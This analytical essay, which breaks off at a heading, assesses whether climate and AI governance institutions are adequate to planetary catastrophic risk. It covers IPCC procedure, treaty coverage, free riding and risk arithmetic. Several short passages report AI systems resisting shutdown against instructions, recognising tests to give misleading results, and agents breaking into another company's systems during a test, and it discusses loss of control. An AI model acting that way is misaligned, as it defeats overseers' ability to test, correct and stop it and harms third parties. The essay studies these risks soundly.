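# Are the Climate and AI Institutions Built So Far Adequate to a Planetary Catastrophic Risk?

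## The institutions and the standard they are judged by

A planetary-scale catastrophic risk is a risk that threatens most or all of humanity and that no state can protect itself from alone. A civil war doesn't qualify, because it can ruin one country without threatening most of humanity. A large asteroid would threaten everyone, but it arguably doesn't qualify either, because one capable space agency might be able to deflect it. Many governments and scientists think that climate change and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) meet both conditions. In September 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, named runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequality as "three existential threats", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). That month, 128 of the 194 speeches in the UN's general debate mentioned AI,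 whereas only five delegations had raised it four years earlier.

Climate change and AI become planetary risks in different ways. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so warming depends on the total that all economies have emitted over time, regardless of where it was emitted. No single emitter could cause or prevent the catastrophe alone. The UN Environment Programme has warned that the world is on course for 2.8°C of warming this century, well above the 2°C limit in the Paris Agreement, as Vasilopoulos reports in *COP31 Ends Without Climate Agreement as Divisions Deepen Over Fossil Fuels*.

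An AI catastrophe could come quickly. The worry centres on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and on the handful of companies that build them. One feared outcome is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them; another is that someone deliberately uses such a system as a weapon. Guterres has warned that the capacity to weaponise AI lies with two countries and a limited number of companies, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) says that no country can remain unaffected, yet rules made by a single country struggle to constrain a technology whose models and data cross borders. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, told Goldberg in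 *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that AI risks arise wherever people deploy the technology without adequate safeguards, not only in a few American and Chinese laboratories.

Experts disagree about the probability of catastrophe in both cases. Climate scientists agree on the mechanism but disagree about the risk of extreme outcomes, which depends on how strongly temperature responds to a given amount of carbon, whether ice sheets or forests will pass a point of no return, and how well societies would cope if they did. AI experts also disagree about the mechanism. Some researchers and industry figures speak of human extinction, while others call the alarm exaggerated and say that it hides existing harms, such as discriminatory algorithms; the Hungarian business news site Portfolio describes both positions in *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026).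 *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, points to one reason why evidence has not settled the matter. People who study digital technologies often cannot get the data they need, whereas climate researchers have rich data and well-understood mechanisms.

### Free riding, promises and ratification

Free riding means benefiting from protection others provide without contributing to it. Suppose a country that emits 2% of the world's greenhouse gases halves its emissions. It bears the whole cost and lowers the world total by 1%. If it does nothing, it still benefits from everyone else's cuts. COP31, the 31st yearly Conference of the Parties to the UN climate convention, met in Antalya in November 2026. Vasilopoulos writes that the Saudi negotiator argued there that Arab countries had produced less than 2% of historical emissions and that wealthy industrial countries should carry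 the main burden. This is a serious argument about fairness, but many governments can make a similar one about their own share, and if all of them act on it, none of them will cut emissions.

The temptation to free-ride may be stronger in AI, since a developer that skips safety tests while its rivals stop to run them also gains an advantage in the market. A single free rider could also do more damage in AI, because while one on climate policy leaves everyone slightly warmer, one on AI safety might build a system that nobody can stop, making everyone else's restraint useless.

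Agreements are the usual remedy for free riding. They can be binding, which creates a legal duty, or voluntary, which creates at most a political expectation. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission limits for industrial countries. The Paris Agreement of 2015 combines both kinds by requiring each member to submit a climate plan, its nationally determined contribution (NDC), without legally obliging it to reach the target in the plan. Worldwide agreements on AI have so far been voluntary. At the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026, 88 countries and international organisations endorsed a declaration calling for a shared collection of safety tools that was expressly "voluntary and non-binding", as Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems* (2026) reports.

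The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, has produced a binding AI convention. GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) explains that the convention differs from earlier soft-law texts because it places legal obligations on states that ratify it. By signing a treaty, a government declares its support and accepts a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose before ratification. It takes on the full obligations only when it ratifies, often after a vote in parliament. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 but never ratified it, so the protocol's limits never bound the country that was then the largest emitter.

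The AI convention is at a similar point. A Council of Europe leaflet lists 21 signatories, including every G7 member, and one ratification. The European Union made that ratification on 15 May 2026, according to the entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. LexBlog explains that the treaty enters into force a little over three months after five parties have ratified it, at least three of them Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Even if four more governments ratified on 4 December 2026, the treaty would bind nobody before April 2027. The lawyer Mujib Jimoh, whose analysis Portfolio summarises, calls this condition "expressive hard law". The treaty has the form of hard law, but its provisions have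 not taken effect, and governments already get credit for signing it.

### The main bodies and agreements

The climate institutions grew over nearly four decades around a single treaty. Most of the AI institutions date from 2023 or later and were not set up under a common treaty or organization.

| Body or agreement | Date | What it does | Legal character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | 1988 | Assesses published climate research for governments | Advisory |
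| UN climate convention (UNFCCC) | 1992, in force 1994 | Sets the general aim; its members meet yearly as the COP | Binding, with broad duties |
| Kyoto Protocol | 1997, in force 2005 | Set emission limits for industrial countries, in two periods ending in 2020 | Binding |
| Paris Agreement | 2015, in force 2016 | Collects national climate plans under a shared temperature goal | Binding procedures, self-chosen targets |
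| AI summits | Since 2023 | Bring leaders and companies together: Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris, New Delhi; Geneva due in 2027 | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act | 2024 | Regulates AI that companies sell or use in the EU | Binding EU law |
| Council of Europe AI convention | 2024, not in force | Ties the use of AI to human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Binding on those that ratify, once in force |
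| Network of AI safety institutes | 2024 | Links government bodies that test advanced models | Voluntary |
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 2025 | Assesses evidence on AI for governments | Advisory |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | 2025 | Gives governments and others a forum on AI rules | No power to make rules |
| US–China dialogue on AI | Agreed September 2026 | Exchanges views on AI risk; plans a channel for incident alerts | Political understanding |

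The newest entry is a dialogue between the United States and China, the two countries that matter most at the frontier of AI. The White House said that the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's term for AI, would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and to warn each other of serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

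Two texts from November 2026 have no row in the table. At COP31 the Turkish and Australian presidencies proposed a pair of political decisions called the Antalya Pact. The EU, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others objected, chiefly because the draft did not mention fossil fuels. UN climate meetings work by consensus, so they adopt a decision only when no party formally objects. The pact therefore has no standing, as Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports, though the parties did adopt decisions on separate agenda items. The other text, from a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, is so far only a call by Guterres for governments to begin discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI risk.

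### Six tests of adequacy

*International AI Institutions* sorts the bodies that scholars have proposed for AI by what they would do: build scientific consensus, build political consensus, coordinate policy, enforce rules, respond to emergencies, run joint research, or distribute benefits. This list is useful for designing an institution, but judging whether existing ones are adequate has to start with the danger and what must happen to reduce it. Six questions cover most of what must happen.

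1. Do the institutions establish the facts, in a form that rival governments accept?
2. Do they cover the relevant actors? Coverage means the states, companies, activities and dangers to which an agreement applies.
3. Do they commit those actors to steps that would lower the risk if carried out?
4. Do they check? Verification is checking by someone other than the party concerned that it has done what it promised.
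5. Do they compel? Enforcement means consequences for a party that breaks a commitment or refuses to join.
6. Do they act in time, before the harm is beyond repair?

Joint research and benefit sharing are no longer separate tests. They may still matter, because a government that gains something from an agreement has more reason to join it and stay in it.

No single body has to pass all six. The IPCC's role, for example, does not include compelling anyone. Climate and AI are each governed by what political scientists call a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions with no one in charge. One body in such a set can find the facts while another makes the rules, so it is fair to put the questions to the whole set of institutions that deals with a risk.

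A strong result on one question does not make up for failure on another, because each job depends on the rest. The Antalya draft acknowledged for the first time that warming is on course to exceed 1.5°C, according to 1news.az's *COP31 climate talks in Antalya collapse without agreement*, but the acknowledgement was lost when the draft failed. Agreement on the facts had not produced agreement on what to do. If nobody checks commitments, honest members cannot be sure that the others are keeping theirs, and so have a reason to slacken. If inspectors find a breach and nothing follows, the inspection achieves little beyond recording it. Even a response that did all of this well would protect no one if it came ten years after the harm had become irreversible.

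Passes earned by different institutions can be combined only if they apply to the same actors and the same dangerous activity. China and the United States both signed the New Delhi declaration, which gives it good coverage, but *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) points out that it set up no mechanism to track whether anyone keeps its voluntary commitments. The EU AI Act has legal force, but only over the European market. Together, the two do not create a rule with legal force over Chinese and American developers.

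How much of each job is enough depends on the problem. If every member prefers to keep an agreement, given what the others do, the agreement is self-enforcing and needs little outside compulsion. If only a dozen companies in two countries could build a dangerous system, an agreement between those two countries might cover enough of the world. A narrow or lightly policed agreement can therefore pass the tests if its supporters can show why the risk in question doesn't require wider coverage or stricter policing.

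### Why small yearly risks set a high standard

In most areas of international law, a decent record of compliance is enough. If members keep a tariff agreement in nineteen cases out of twenty, trade continues and the twentieth case goes to arbitration. After a catastrophe, however, there may be no chance to correct the mistake, and a risk that looks negligible in any one year is no longer negligible over many years.

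Let p be the probability of catastrophe in any one year, and suppose for simplicity that it is the same every year and that the years are independent. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − p, the chance of getting through n years is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the yearly risk p is 0.1%, the risk over a century is about 9.5%. If p is 1%, the risk over a century is about 63%. An institution that halved the yearly risk from 1% to 0.5% would have achieved something remarkable by the normal standards of diplomacy, but the risk over the century would still be about 39%. Keeping the risk over the century to 1% would require a yearly risk of about 0.01%.

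These numbers illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates of climate or AI risk. The assumption of a constant risk is also wrong for both, perhaps in opposite ways. Climate risk grows with the amount of carbon in the atmosphere, so the yearly probability should rise for as long as emissions continue. AI risk might be concentrated in a few years when capabilities exceed the means of control, and then fall, or it might not fall at all. Still, the lesson holds under many changes to the model. Someone who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at only one in a thousand per year would be considered a sceptic in most circles, yet is committed to a chance of nearly one in ten over a century unless something lowers the yearly figure. One can therefore hold the institutions to a high standard without first settling which experts are right.

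### Adequate now, or a sound start

People who argue about these institutions often have different claims in mind. One is that the institutions are adequate now, meaning that even if they never worked better than they do in December 2026, they would keep the risk at a level people could reasonably accept. Another is that they are a sound start, meaning that they are not yet adequate but can become so before the harm arrives. The first claim depends on present performance, while the second needs evidence about how fast the institutions are improving and how much time is left.

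Over a century, a weak institution that keeps improving can match one that was ten times as effective at the outset. If a yearly risk begins at 1% and institutions cut it by a tenth each year, to 0.9%, then 0.81%, and so on, the total risk over the century is about 9.5%. That is the same as for a yearly risk that stood at 0.1% throughout. But if the improvement stops, the total rises back towards 63%, the figure for a constant yearly risk of 1%. More than half of the 9.5% also falls within the first seven years, while the institution is still weak.

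Much of the reaction to COP31 depended on this difference. Li Gao, the head of China's delegation, was disappointed by the lack of a deal but argued that nobody should take it for a failure of multilateralism, according to Khaama Press' *COP31 Ends Without Climate Deal Amid Fossil Fuel Disputes*. He has a point. The collapse cancels no earlier obligation, as 1news.az notes, and the Paris Agreement came six years after the last comparable breakdown, at Copenhagen in 2009. But this defence supports only the claim to a sound start, because emissions kept adding to the total throughout those six years.

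Hardly anyone in office claims that the AI institutions are adequate now. Guterres said in Bridgetown that bodies created after the Second World War, including the UN, are "not adequately equipped" for a shift of power from states to a few companies, dpa-AFX reports. He wants governments to develop a new framework within a year, with independent oversight, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). It is less clear whether the existing institutions can grow. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, doubts it in what may be the most important case, cooperation between the US and China. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he suggests that the limited results of the September summit between Trump and Xi may already be close to the most that the relationship will allow. He still thinks that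 talking could help both governments understand the risks. But if he is right about the limit, the two countries will agree to little more than the alert channel, and nobody should count on it leading to something stronger.

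## How scientific panels establish the facts

Governments that cannot agree on what to do may still agree on what is happening. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) exists to help them agree on the facts about climate change. It does no research of its own. Every five to seven years, unpaid scientists review the published research for it, and its 195 member governments approve a summary of the findings. The UN's AI panel, which first met in March 2026, copied the idea of a standing scientific body but does not need governments to approve its findings. This makes it much faster but leaves governments freer to ignore it.

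### From outline to approved summary

An IPCC assessment begins with scoping, or deciding what it will cover. For the seventh assessment (AR7), the IPCC's elected leadership and a group of selected scientists met in Kuala Lumpur in December 2024 to draft outlines of three reports, one each on the physical science, the impacts of warming, and ways of cutting emissions. Governments met in Hangzhou in February 2025 to consider the drafts, as Business Standard's *IPCC gathers in China to draft outlines of seventh assessment report* describes, and agreed on the outlines.

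After governments approve an outline, governments and observer organisations nominate experts, and the IPCC's leadership picks the authors, of whom AR7 has 664. Each report has a cut-off date, and authors must leave anything published later to the next assessment, as the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, explained in Hindustan Times' *IPCC to deliver ‘synthesis’ report only by end of 2029*. Other experts review the first draft, then experts and governments both comment on the second. In October 2026 two of the three AR7 groups were preparing for the review of their first drafts and the third was still writing, according to UA.News' *IPCC scientists continue AR7 work despite deadlock*.

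The last step is approval by governments, which negotiate only the summary for policymakers because the full reports run to thousands of pages. Delegates go through the summary line by line and adopt each sentence by consensus, while authors in the room check that each change still agrees with the underlying chapters. A government therefore cannot easily insert a claim that the scientists reject, but it can hold out until an unwelcome true statement is made vaguer or removed.

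This effort gives governments a text that none of them can easily disown. Once it is adopted, all governments recognise its findings as the factual basis for their talks, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Klimawandel* (2026). A COP negotiator who disputes a finding has to explain why their own government accepted it. This pressure is weaker on governments that stay away, as the United States, the IPCC's biggest funder, did in Hangzhou.

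The process is slow and makes the panels cautious. Portfolio's *Óriási károkat okozhat Trump lépése a globális klímaügynek* (2025) reports that Diana Ürge-Vorsatz, a vice-chair of the IPCC, complained after the Hangzhou meeting that delegates had challenged, replaced or deleted terms such as "Paris Agreement" and "fossil fuels" in working documents. This happened at the outline stage, before writing had begun. Despite this caution, the reports have grown steadily more alarming since the first one in 1990.

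### The fight over the seventh assessment

Every five years, the members of the Paris Agreement assess their collective progress in a global stocktake. The next one ends at COP33 in 2028, and governments have argued since January 2024 about whether the IPCC's AR7 reports should be ready for it. By October 2026 they had failed six times in a row to agree on dates for the reports, according to Down To Earth's *IPCC fails to agree on climate science report timeline for sixth time*. Reuters, in *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026), calls the deadlock unprecedented in the IPCC's history.

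Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, Iran, Iraq, Algeria, Syria and Belarus want the reports on impacts and on emission cuts to appear in 2029, after the stocktake. They argue that a tighter schedule would overload reviewers and exclude scientists from poorer countries. Their argument has some merit. Kenya has made a similar complaint, and some scientists in poorer countries struggle to publish before the cut-off date or to take time off for unpaid IPCC work. But the Least Developed Countries group, whose members presumably have the fewest scientists to spare, wants the reports in time for the stocktake and calls delay a betrayal.

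Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* reports that in Addis Ababa in October, Zambia suggested governments could meet the 2028 date and protect participation in other ways, such as avoiding overlapping reviews. Delegates also discussed paying for two representatives from each developing country instead of one, which the secretariat estimated could raise the cost of completing AR7 by up to a quarter. Neither idea produced a deal. The session overran, some delegates from small island states left to catch flights, and Skea suspended the session on 16 October.

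Talks resumed online on 1 December. Early on 4 December, governments approved about 10 million Swiss francs for 2027, which keeps the IPCC running. A French diplomatic source quoted in La Nación's *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos* said opponents of the 2028 date had first proposed a partial budget that would have limited the IPCC's work. They gave way to a coalition from five continents, which China had joined.

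The IPCC's work schedule will remain undecided until its next plenary, in Singapore in March 2027, according to Europa Press' *El IPCC sigue sin acordar el calendario de trabajo*. UA.News' *Климатическая группа ООН отложила финансирование ключевых встреч* adds that funding for some of the meetings on which the next reports depend is also undecided until then. Nearly 120 report authors have promised in an open letter to carry on regardless, pointing out that an assessment cannot inform decisions made before it is published.

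### Whether shared science leads to action

Tony Oweke, who once negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that a scientific body can spur collective action if it balances credibility with political legitimacy. He cites climate change as an example.

The IPCC's record supports a weaker claim, that its assessments have influenced goals, rulings and declarations. They have informed every major UN climate agreement for three decades and helped to put the 1.5°C goal into the Paris Agreement, and international courts have cited them. In 2023 the first stocktake found that progress was far too slow, and COP28 responded by calling on the world to move away from fossil fuels, as Dawn's *Nations fail to break deadlock on UN climate report timing* recalls. That call came 33 years after the first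 IPCC report, and the IPCC has warned that the world is on course to cross 1.5°C in the early 2030s.

Even the effect on texts is hard to measure, because governments that already meant to act may have supported the IPCC and signed the treaties for the same reasons. In that case, the science deserves less of the credit. The best evidence that the assessments matter may be the resistance to them. Governments rarely spend nearly three years contesting the date of a document they expect to have no effect, and Portfolio suggests the states resisting the 2028 date fear more pressure to cut their emissions.

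If so, the pressure depends on a scheduled decision at which governments must respond to the findings. Governments that agree on the facts are also still just as tempted to free-ride.

### The UN's AI panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. In the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have some way to guide the panel and a larger role in nominating its experts, but richer countries opposed any government influence. The panel has no equivalent of the IPCC's approval session.

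The UN panel's 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates (Shein, 2026, *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*). They serve for three years in a personal capacity. The General Assembly appointed them by recorded vote rather than by consensus, and the United States voted against. Two members are American, but the US government, which has the most frontier AI developers on its territory, has not endorsed the panel.

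The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met, online, on 3 March 2026. In *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres said its members were "in a race against time". Its *Preliminary Report* came out 120 days later, on 1 July, just before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has since begun to publish shorter thematic briefs, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), and is due to deliver an annual report to the second Dialogue in May 2027.

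The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) finds that AI capabilities are improving faster than methods of managing risk, but says only that this gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". One route is misuse, in which AI gives novices the technical ability to do serious damage, for example through cyberattacks or biotechnology. The other is loss of control, since developers lack reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. In laboratory settings, AI systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and leading systems are getting better at recognising when they are being tested and producing misleading results.

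The panel does not estimate the probability of either route. It acknowledges that studies show AI lowering the expertise needed to make biological agents, but says that scientists still poorly understand how large the risk is. The panel does not cover military AI, because the resolution limits it to civilian uses.

At the launch, Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities grow. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes his statement. It means that nobody has shown these systems to be safe, which is alarming enough, but it does not establish how dangerous they are. The lack of a guarantee is consistent with a risk of one in two and with a risk of one in a million.

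Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. An interim version appeared in May 2024, and full editions followed in 2025 and 2026. According to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, thirty countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN have representatives on a panel that advises him, and the report's procedures call for it to acknowledge where and why experts disagree. The interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), published by Britain's science ministry (DSIT), states that the chair has ultimate responsibility for the text.

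| | IPCC | UN AI panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes | 664 authors for AR7 | 40 members | Experts under one chair |
| Who has the last word | Governments, on the summary | The members, by broad consensus | The chair, with advice from government nominees |
| How often | Every five to seven years | Yearly, with briefs in between | Full editions in 2025 and 2026 |
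| Subject | Climate change | Benefits and risks of civilian AI | Capabilities and risks of advanced AI |
| Main occasion | COPs and the global stocktake | Global Dialogue | AI summits |

The two AI reports overlap too much to confirm each other independently. Bengio was involved in both, and the UN panel cites the 2026 Safety Report for several of its most important claims about risk. The UN panel mainly adds standing, because it has a mandate from the General Assembly and members from all five UN regions. According to Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, the panel's co-chairs present its work as a common baseline for governments everywhere, including those of countries that develop no AI.

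### Independence, development and access to data

Critics doubt that the panel is as independent as the UN claims. Oweke notes that four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, and that governments adopted a vague resolution that left the panel's working methods open. Guterres answers that members serve in a personal capacity, under conflict-of-interest safeguards. Private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, so a panel without industry scientists would know less about its subject. Four members cannot produce a broad consensus on their own, but they might be able to weaken one, depending on how the panel settles disagreements, which the resolution did not specify.

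McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, objects instead to the panel's assumptions about development. He argues that the panel criticizes the concentration of AI in a few companies while promoting a rapid spread of AI that depends on those companies' chips, cloud services and models. He thinks that deciding what counts as an opportunity or a risk is political, however balanced the evidence is.

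The panel concedes part of this. It warns that countries relying on foreign models may lose practical control over standards and safeguards, and that access to AI does not by itself bring benefits. Its mandate also bars it from prescribing policy, so it could hardly recommend the redistribution of control that McNeil wants. But the panel did suggest that a Global Fund on AI "may help", which weakens this defence. For catastrophic risk, the breadth of the mandate may matter more than its slant. The report covers schools, farming, health care and much else, so loss of control over AI gets only a few paragraphs.

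The most serious of the three problems is access to data, which climate researchers have and AI researchers often lack. The companies that build frontier models keep them in-house and largely design the safety tests, and government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. The panel concludes that assurance of safety depends largely on "developer goodwill".

Its mandate is to synthesise existing research, so, like its readers, it depends on evidence that AI developers publish or allow others to produce. For example, its account of dangerous cyber capabilities describes how an AI model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The account cites publications by Anthropic, the American company that developed the model. It also cites Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, which fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with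 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Mozilla's evidence comes from outside Anthropic, but Anthropic had restricted the model to selected organisations and so decided who could produce such evidence.

Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said in a UN press release that the realities in the report were "independently verified, and impossible to set aside". The panel's own account of who holds the test data does not support the claim of independent verification.

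### Acting before the evidence is clear

The panel calls its central difficulty the evidence dilemma. Governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but by the time the evidence exists, it may be too late to use it. One study the panel cites found that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would grow between 2.7-fold and 5.7-fold in the ten months between the preliminary report and the second Dialogue. Over a six-year cycle like the IPCC's, it would grow more than a thousandfold, and the assessment would describe systems no longer in use.

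A simple model shows when it makes sense to act early. Let p be the probability that a danger is real, L the loss if it strikes, and C the cost of a precaution that would prevent it. Let q be the probability that, if the danger is real, conclusive evidence comes too late. Acting now costs C in every case. Waiting costs nothing if the danger is unreal; if it is real, waiting costs L with probability q and C with probability 1 − q. Acting now is therefore cheaper on average when

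C < p[qL + (1 − q)C].

If a catastrophe has a 10% probability, and there is a 50% chance that evidence of it would arrive too late to act on, a precaution is worth taking at once when it costs less than about 5% of the loss. If the evidence is certain to arrive in time, waiting is better, however large the loss. Two people who agree on the probability of an AI catastrophe can disagree about regulation because they expect different amounts of warning.

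At the launch, Guterres told governments "do not wait" and said they could no longer say they did not know, according to UN News (2026). The model supports his advice if q is high and C is low, but it also assumes that the precaution works. The panel found more than 40 types of AI governance instrument, but only limited evidence of how well any of them work in practice. A precaution can also do harm, for instance by delaying a useful medical tool, and C should include that harm.

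The panel considers the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", and most of its proposals would lower q by producing evidence sooner. It wants more realistic tests, methods for inspecting what happens inside a model, and monitoring after release, including reports of serious incidents. But models may recognise the tests, outsiders need deeper access to inspect a closed model, and developers cannot monitor an open one once people have downloaded it. Incident reports arrive only after something has gone wrong. Less than two weeks after the panel published its laboratory examples, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test.

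## Which states, companies and dangers are covered

Hugging Face was the victim of that break-in, but the rules that mattered were those that applied to OpenAI. No safety rule for Hugging Face's own models would have prevented the break-in. An agreement's coverage therefore limits how much protection it can give, and some dangers require wider coverage than others.

### When one outsider is enough

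In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett classifies global problems by how countries' efforts combine. Some problems depend on total effort. Avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide emissions in Chile does as much good as avoiding one in Canada, so an agreement that leaves out many emitters can still slow warming. Other problems depend on the weakest country's effort. Smallpox could return to any country as long as it survived in one, so the eradication campaign succeeded only when it had cleared the last country, Somalia, in 1977.

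In weakest-link problems such as eradicating smallpox, the last country usually wants to get rid of the disease once every other country has done so, and the others have good reason to pay if it can't afford to. An AI developer outside a safety agreement, however, may profit from staying out.

Suppose that ten companies develop frontier AI and that an agreement binds nine of them and removes all risk from those nine. Each unbound company has an independent probability p of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The total yearly risk is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ with no companies bound and p with nine bound. If p is 1%, the agreement cuts the total from about 9.6% to 1%. If p is 50%, the total falls only from 99.9% to 50%. Small risks roughly add up, so in the first case AI safety behaves much like a total-effort problem. In the second, the one unbound company keeps the total risk very high despite the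 other nine companies' restraint.

Developers may not be equally dangerous. If nine careful companies carry a risk of 1% each and a reckless one carries 50%, the total risk is about 54%. Binding the nine careful companies lowers it to 50%, while binding only the reckless one lowers it to less than 9%. But the careful companies are probably the most willing to sign.

So far the tenth company has carried on as before, but it might also take over the others' customers, staff and chips. Let d be the share of the nine companies' dangerous work that moves to it, and suppose that the risk moves with the work. The tenth company then does as much dangerous work as 1 + 9d companies did before, and the total risk is

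1 − (1 − p)¹⁺⁹ᵈ.

If half the work moves, the total risk is 5.4% instead of 1% in the low-risk case, and 97.8% instead of 50% in the high-risk case. If all of it moves, the agreement achieves nothing. Economists call the equivalent problem in climate policy "leakage", as when a steelworks moves to a country with laxer emission rules. Binding nine companies could also make the tenth safer, since it would have less reason to skip tests with no rival close behind. There is little evidence on which effect would be larger, because no such agreement has yet taken effect.

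### Climate treaties cover nearly every state

The UN climate convention has 198 parties, including every UN member state and the EU. The Paris Agreement has nearly as many, but it no longer includes the United States, the world's second-largest emitter. President Trump ordered the withdrawal on 20 January 2025. The UN received formal notice a week later, and the withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026. Iran, Libya and Yemen are also outside the agreement.

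On 7 January 2026 Trump also ordered a withdrawal from the convention itself. Under Article 25, a party can leave no sooner than one year after the UN receives its notice. The United States is therefore still a party as of 4 December 2026 and cannot leave before January 2027.

Leaving the convention may be harder to reverse than leaving the Paris Agreement. President Biden's return to the agreement in 2021 took 30 days, but only parties to the convention can belong to the agreement. A future president would have to rejoin the convention first, and American lawyers disagree about whether the Senate's consent from 1992 would still be enough. If it isn't, rejoining would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

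The United States emits about 11% of the world's greenhouse gases each year and has emitted about a quarter of all the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels since the Industrial Revolution. Even without it, members of the Paris Agreement account for more than four-fifths of yearly emissions. Climate change is a total-effort problem, so cuts by those members can still achieve a lot. The indirect damage from US withdrawal could be larger if other governments came to resent American free riding, but no other country left during the first withdrawal, from November 2020 to February 2021.

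Membership in the convention is wide, but it only weakly covers several activities that affect the climate. Emissions count toward the total of the country where they are released, so when Germans burn oil bought from Norway, the emissions count as Germany's. National totals exclude emissions from international flights and shipping, which governments deal with through two other UN agencies.

Many governments report little or nothing about their military emissions. The Paris Agreement does not exempt militaries, but the reporting rules let governments merge military figures with other categories to keep them confidential. *Estimating the Military's Global Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2022), by Stuart Parkinson and Linsey Cottrell, attributes about 5.5% of global emissions to armed forces and their suppliers. The figure is rough because they had to extrapolate from the few militaries that publish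 usable data. If it is right, this gap in coverage is about half the size of the one left by the United States.

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example by spraying tiny particles into the upper atmosphere. The Paris Agreement's targets do not govern it because it does not cut emissions. In 2010 the members of the UN biodiversity convention called for caution about geoengineering, but their decision is not binding, and the United States has never joined the convention. Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated in *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection Tactics and Costs in the First 15 Years of Deployment* (2018) that a modest programme would cost about $2.25 billion a year. Many governments could afford that alone, and any one of them could change the temperature and rainfall of everyone else. A ban would therefore have to cover every country able and willing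 to do it. This makes geoengineering more like the high-risk case with ten AI developers than like the rest of climate policy.

### A human-rights treaty with large exemptions

No binding AI agreement comes close to the climate convention's coverage. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which only the EU has ratified, applies to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* explains that the text does not explicitly cover other companies' use of AI and leaves the matter to individual states. Article 3 requires members to address the risks from private companies, but lets each member choose between applying the treaty's own obligations and taking "other appropriate measures". Private companies build most frontier models, so even if the United States ratified, the treaty's effect on them would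 depend on what the US government considered appropriate.

The convention also excludes national defence, and members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. A further exemption covers research on systems not yet available outside the laboratory, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This may be the most important gap for loss of control, because a system could escape its developers before they release it. A government could argue that such tests fall inside or outside the exemption, depending on whether it wants to regulate them.

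Negotiators accepted these gaps partly to get governments to sign. Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media (*Europe adopts first "binding" treaty on AI*) that Britain and the United States had lobbied for a lighter approach. He was not surprised that Israel was willing to take part, since the treaty would not cover its use of AI in the war in Gaza. GPPi expects the exemptions to weaken the treaty but says the compromises made it accessible to more countries. China is still absent, and GPPi thinks the treaty's value will depend on whether countries beyond Europe ratify it.

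### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

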